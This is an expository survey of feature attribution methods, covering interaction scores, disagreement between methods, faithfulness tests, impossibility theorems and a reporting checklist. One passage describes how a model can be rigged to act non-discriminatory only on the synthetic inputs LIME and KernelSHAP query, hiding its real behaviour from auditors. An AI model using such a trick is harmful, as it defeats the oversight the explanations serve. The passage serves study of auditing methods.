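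Long inputs are difficult because they contain so many possible groups. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each important interaction then leaves a pattern in the model's outputs that a decoding algorithm can use to identify the words involved. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of random masks up to 20% better than single-feature methods did. Its scores measure how the output depends on whether the number of masked words in a group is odd or even, so they are not dividends.

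*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the tree-based estimators described earlier from single features to groups. Across 54 datasets, its method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than the best earlier estimators with both small and large samples, and it can handle thousands of features. Using sampling to correct the trees' errors improves single-feature scores but can worsen estimates for groups of three or more. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features.

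They used 2,048 model calls to explain how SigLIP-2, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, reached one of its scores. Here the user wants to know the interactions, because a score for each pair of a word and an image patch can show which word the model matched with which patch, and separate scores for words and patches cannot.

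## What attribution scores tell a user about a model

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who use these methods day to day. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most considered two methods to conflict if they named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought score sizes could not be compared across methods.

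Krishna and colleagues therefore built six measures of agreement that ignore the size of the scores. Occlusion and the Shapley value agree perfectly on all six for the running example f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 6x₁²x₂, although occlusion gives scores of (9, 6, 2) and the Shapley value gives (6, 3, 2).

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same image regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

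Some of the higher figures mean little. One measure counts how many of their top five features two methods share, but the criminal records have only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

Gradients agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed consistently with Integrated Gradients, but the first pair disagreed strongly with the second. This matches the earlier distinction between methods that return rates of change and methods that multiply those rates by the feature's value, so much of the measured disagreement is between methods that compute different quantities.

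In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the criminal-records network. When the two explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because if a model has learned something odd, an accurate explanation of it will look wrong.

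Fourteen participants said they ran into such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do, is therefore based on only 12 of 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanations from different methods agree more. This may confuse users less, but two explanations can agree and both be misleading.

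Even a single method can give conflicting rankings when someone retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose two models predict equally well, but one relies more on feature 1 and the other more on feature 2. A faithful and complete ranking must put feature 1 first for one model and feature 2 first for the other, so it isn't stable. A Lasso creates this situation when it keeps one of two correlated genes and drops the other. The result matters to someone who wants to learn about the genes, but it isn't an objection to a score that describes one fixed model.

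### Testing faithfulness without a right answer

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does. Researchers rarely know the correct scores for a real model, so they test faithfulness indirectly.

Insertion and deletion tests, which Sarpong and Commey trace to Petsiuk and colleagues, use the scores as a ranking. An insertion test adds features to the baseline from the highest score to the lowest, much as in WeightedSHAP's error area, and the output should rise quickly. A deletion test starts from the full input and removes features in the same order, and the output should fall quickly. On the running function, the two tests favour different rankings:

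| Ranking | Outputs during insertion | Outputs during deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 9, 11 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3, 5, 11 | 2, 0, 0 |

The Shapley values rank the features 1, 2, 3, which does better on insertion. Giving the whole disputed 6 to feature 1 produces scores of (9, 0, 2) and the ranking 1, 3, 2, which does better on deletion because feature 2 contributes nothing once feature 1 is removed. Integrated Gradients gives features 2 and 3 the same score, so its results depend on how the software breaks ties.

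A good score on either test shows that the ranking predicts how the model responds to that kind of removal, but not that the amounts assigned to the inputs are right. The output may also drop because the masked input is unrealistic.

To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues remove the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, train a new model on what remains and measure the drop in accuracy. If accuracy drops much more than it does after removing random features, the top-ranked features held information that the remaining features cannot replace. But this result depends on the data as much as on the original model. In the earlier example, where f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and x₂ always copies x₁, a faithful method gives all the credit to x₁. Removing x₁ does not lower accuracy, because the new model can use x₂ instead, so the faithful method fails the test. Retraining also takes a lot of computation,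 and is impossible for a user who can only query the model.

Adebayo and colleagues test whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. They replace the trained weights with random ones, or train a model on shuffled labels, and check whether the attribution map changes. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, fails both tests. Its maps can look convincing because they follow the shapes in the picture regardless of what the network has learned. Passing the tests is only weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that used the weights only to generate random numbers would also pass.

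An attribution map can also stay the same when the model has changed. *Playing the Network Backward*, which describes attribution as a game on the network, measures how far the distribution of routes through the network shifts when the weights are randomised. This distance separates trained from randomised networks even when their maps look alike. That helps a researcher studying the backward calculation, but a user who sees only the map cannot tell the two networks apart.

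Researchers can also test attribution methods on a model whose important inputs are known. Bastings and colleagues add class-revealing words to the training texts, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether each method ranks them near the top. A good result shows that the method can find that kind of shortcut. But a word that works as a shortcut by itself has a mainly independent effect, and most methods assign independent effects to the right feature. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a method handles interactions, where the methods differ most.

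Human annotations are a poorer standard. ERASER, a benchmark for text models, compares the words a method scores highly with the words people marked as evidence. Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well on other tests often miss the marked words. The mismatch may come from the model, which may have used different evidence from the annotators, and a faithful explanation would show that. The same doubt applies to a recent result for images. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation located objects better than all its competitors on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

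Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular measures of faithfulness, so the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. For the same reason, the infidelity results of Deng and colleagues may not hold on other measures.

### Language models and deliberate deception

Sarpong and Commey recommend methods for tables, images, text classifiers and several other areas, but none for large language models. They list several obstacles: the same prompt can produce different outputs, gradients take a lot of computation in very large models, and it is unclear whether to score parts of words, whole words or documents. The word-removal test described earlier used only a small language model.

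Scores for language models can also depend heavily on the format of the task. Pollard and Wray found that most of their video question-answering models rely mainly on text, but they could increase the video's contribution by adding answer options to each question. Their scores describe how a model handles a particular multiple-choice test, which may differ from how it uses video elsewhere.

Someone who wants to hide a model's behaviour can exploit the way attribution methods query it. Slack and colleagues showed how LIME and KernelSHAP can be made to produce explanations that make a discriminatory model look harmless. The model discriminates on realistic inputs but follows a non-discriminatory rule on the unrealistic inputs that these methods generate. A deletion test that uses similar unrealistic inputs could then confirm the false explanation.

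Someone can also manipulate the input to change its attributions. Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues found that, for several gradient-based methods, tiny changes to an image can greatly alter the attribution map while barely affecting the prediction. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump at the boundaries between linear pieces, even though the output is continuous there.

### The impossibility theorem

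In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether users can answer specific questions about how a model behaves near an input from its attribution scores. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

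Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness**, which is another name for additivity.
- **Linearity**, in a narrower sense than before. If the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score must be what it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline, or at least part of a baseline distribution, lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

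A user might apply a rule to the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The rule has a lowest chance of being right over all models that rise in a given way, and another over all models that fall in a given way. By the theorem, these two chances sum to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves (½ + ½).

The proof needs only models that depend on a single feature. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, consider three models that follow straight lines between these points:

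| Model near the input | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Falling | 0 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By the two properties, features that the model ignores score zero and the remaining feature receives the whole difference of 2. No rule based only on the score can distinguish the three models. We can also give the feature any score by keeping a model flat near the input and changing its output at the baseline. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

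The failure here occurs around the input the user asked about, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees only that a failure occurs in some neighbourhood, possibly a distant one.

### How often the scores mislead

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule could fail on a few contrived models and work on most others. Bilodeau and colleagues test this possibility on the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, for a certain range of baseline distributions, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these functions. For example, when n = 2 and the baselines have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

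They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher, on average, when the feature was above its original value or below it. They then tried to predict this direction from the feature's score. In a second task, they tried to use the size of the score to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

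SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses small random changes did much better on some tabular tasks. All the methods performed close to random guessing on images.

Part of this result may come from the rule used to predict the direction of change, which treats a high score as a sign that increasing the feature increases the output. This can fail even for a linear model. If f(x) = 3x, the baseline is 0 and the input is −1, the score is −3, yet raising x raises the output. Dividing the score by the input minus the baseline would give the correct slope of 3. This sign problem may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no input lies below the minimum. The theorem applies to any rule, so it would still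 hold for a better one.

### Direct queries and restricted models

Bilodeau and colleagues identify several cases in which their result does not apply. If the model is linear, common attribution methods recover its behaviour. If the question concerns a small enough change, the gradient gives a reliable answer. Requiring the model's output to change gradually is not enough, because the three models above can be made to change as gradually as we like.

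The most direct solution is to run the model. To find out whether the output responds to a feature within a distance δ, a user can try n random values of that feature and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this test never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with a probability of

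1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the estimate is about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the difference between two outputs, so one can object that they were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. In the table above, the only active feature does account for the whole increase of 2 in each of the three models. The gradient has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a large difference between two outputs. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, but its gradient at 1 is 0.034. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to the feature, while Gradient × Input makes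 the feature look almost irrelevant.

The objection is fair to the methods, but people also use the scores to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival results. A criterion could also score near zero because it helps in some coalitions and hurts in others.

If everyone used the same complete and linear method, there would be no disagreement, but users still couldn't answer these questions from the scores. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey read it that way.

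### Relevant features that score zero

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues make a different criticism, based on logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that features with no role in guaranteeing a prediction can get larger Shapley values than features essential to it.

The argument depends on a definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their input values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

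*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that can each be 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −½ when x₂ = 0 and 1½ when x₂ = 1. The input being explained is (1, 1), and when a feature is absent, the output is averaged over all its possible values.

| Features present | Masked output |
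|---|---|
| none | ¾ |
| {1} | 1 |
| {2} | 1¼ |
| {1, 2} | 1 |

Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. But fixing feature 1 first raises the average output by ¼, and fixing it second lowers the average by ¼, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing feature 2 first raises the average by ½, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is ¼.

We can see where the ¼ comes from by computing the Shapley values for each of the four possible baselines:

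| Baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ½ | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −½ | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | ¼ |

Feature 1 changes the output in two comparisons, but in opposite directions, so its effects cancel. When (0, 0) is the baseline, feature 2 gets credit because switching it on would raise the output if x₁ were still 0. This is true of the model, but it is irrelevant to what guarantees the output at (1, 1).

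Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how common such cases are by examining all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at each of the 16 possible inputs.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
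| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasize the percentages of functions with problems and conclude that Shapley values for explanation are fundamentally flawed. The worst problems look less severe when measured by the share of inputs affected, which can be calculated from their counts. The functions also include every possible pattern of outputs, and no one would train a model to produce most of these patterns. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can arise with any number of binary features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs.

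Relevance is one reasonable meaning of importance, but it doesn't measure how much a feature changes the output. Occlusion always gives an irrelevant feature a score of zero, because removing that feature never changes the prediction. But it can also give relevant features zero, as it does for both values in the earlier example "1 OR 1".

### Repairing the scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault to the masked outputs that SHAP feeds into the Shapley formula, not to the formula itself. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps the formula but replaces those outputs with quantities that depend on whether the prediction stays the same. In one version, a coalition of features has value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0 under this rule because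 adding it never makes an insufficient coalition sufficient.

The repair changes what the scores measure. If each feature in the running example can be 0 or 1, it takes all three together to guarantee the function's output of 11, so each gets a score of ⅓. The scores no longer show that feature 1 adds 3 units by itself or that feature 3 adds 2.

For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues let the user choose how far apart two outputs can be and still count as the same. With a distance of 2, features 1 and 2 are sufficient in the running function, because fixing them leaves an output of either 9 or 11. Features 1 and 2 then score ½ each, and feature 3 drops to 0. A small change in the chosen distance can therefore remove a feature from the explanation.

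Other researchers have proposed importance measures that don't use Shapley values, but *The Explanation Game* argues that these can also give unsatisfactory results. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, suggests measures derived from the Shapley value as possible remedies.

The repaired scores are clearly better for a user who needs to know which facts guarantee a decision. But dividing a predicted house price among the house's features still requires scores that measure how much each feature contributes to the price.

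### Five choices and a reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey traces many of these disagreements and failures to five choices that users often don't see:

- **Value function:** how the method computes masked outputs.
- **Reference:** the baseline, or the distribution of baselines.
- **Path:** the route from the baseline to the input, such as the straight line in Integrated Gradients.
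- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs the method tries, as in LIME.
- **Conservation rule:** what quantity a layer-wise method passes back through the network, and how it divides it.

They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods make the same choices wherever those choices apply. Before reporting a disagreement, a user should check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare their value functions and baselines, and then measure the approximation error of each. Most of the pairs that Krishna and colleagues compared would fail the second check because their value functions or baselines differ. These checks don't tell a data scientist which method to use, but they show that the choice depends on which question the data scientist wants to answer.

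Their checklist asks authors to report ten things. The right-hand column summarises their own illustration, a model that predicts loan defaults.

| Item | What to report | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output to explain | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | 14 columns of the dataset |
| 3 | The baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 rows of training data |
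| 4 | The value function or perturbation distribution | Marginal average |
| 5 | The path, or how the method samples coalitions | Exact TreeSHAP |
| 6 | Which properties the method satisfies | Additivity, symmetry, consistency and others |
| 7 | Approximation error and randomness | No sampling error |
| 8 | Results of a randomisation test | Scores change when the weights are random |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
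| 10 | Known problems that may apply | Income and debt ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Even a completed checklist can leave gaps, as in this example. Item 9 requires two measures, but the example includes only one. The claim of "no sampling error" is true only for the 1,000 chosen rows, since a different sample would give somewhat different scores.

Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It would let another researcher reproduce the scores and see what they are relative to. But none of its ten items covers what decision the scores are supposed to inform, which Bilodeau and colleagues consider crucial to define. A lender could complete all ten and still use the scores to tell an applicant that a higher income would help, without running the model on a higher income.
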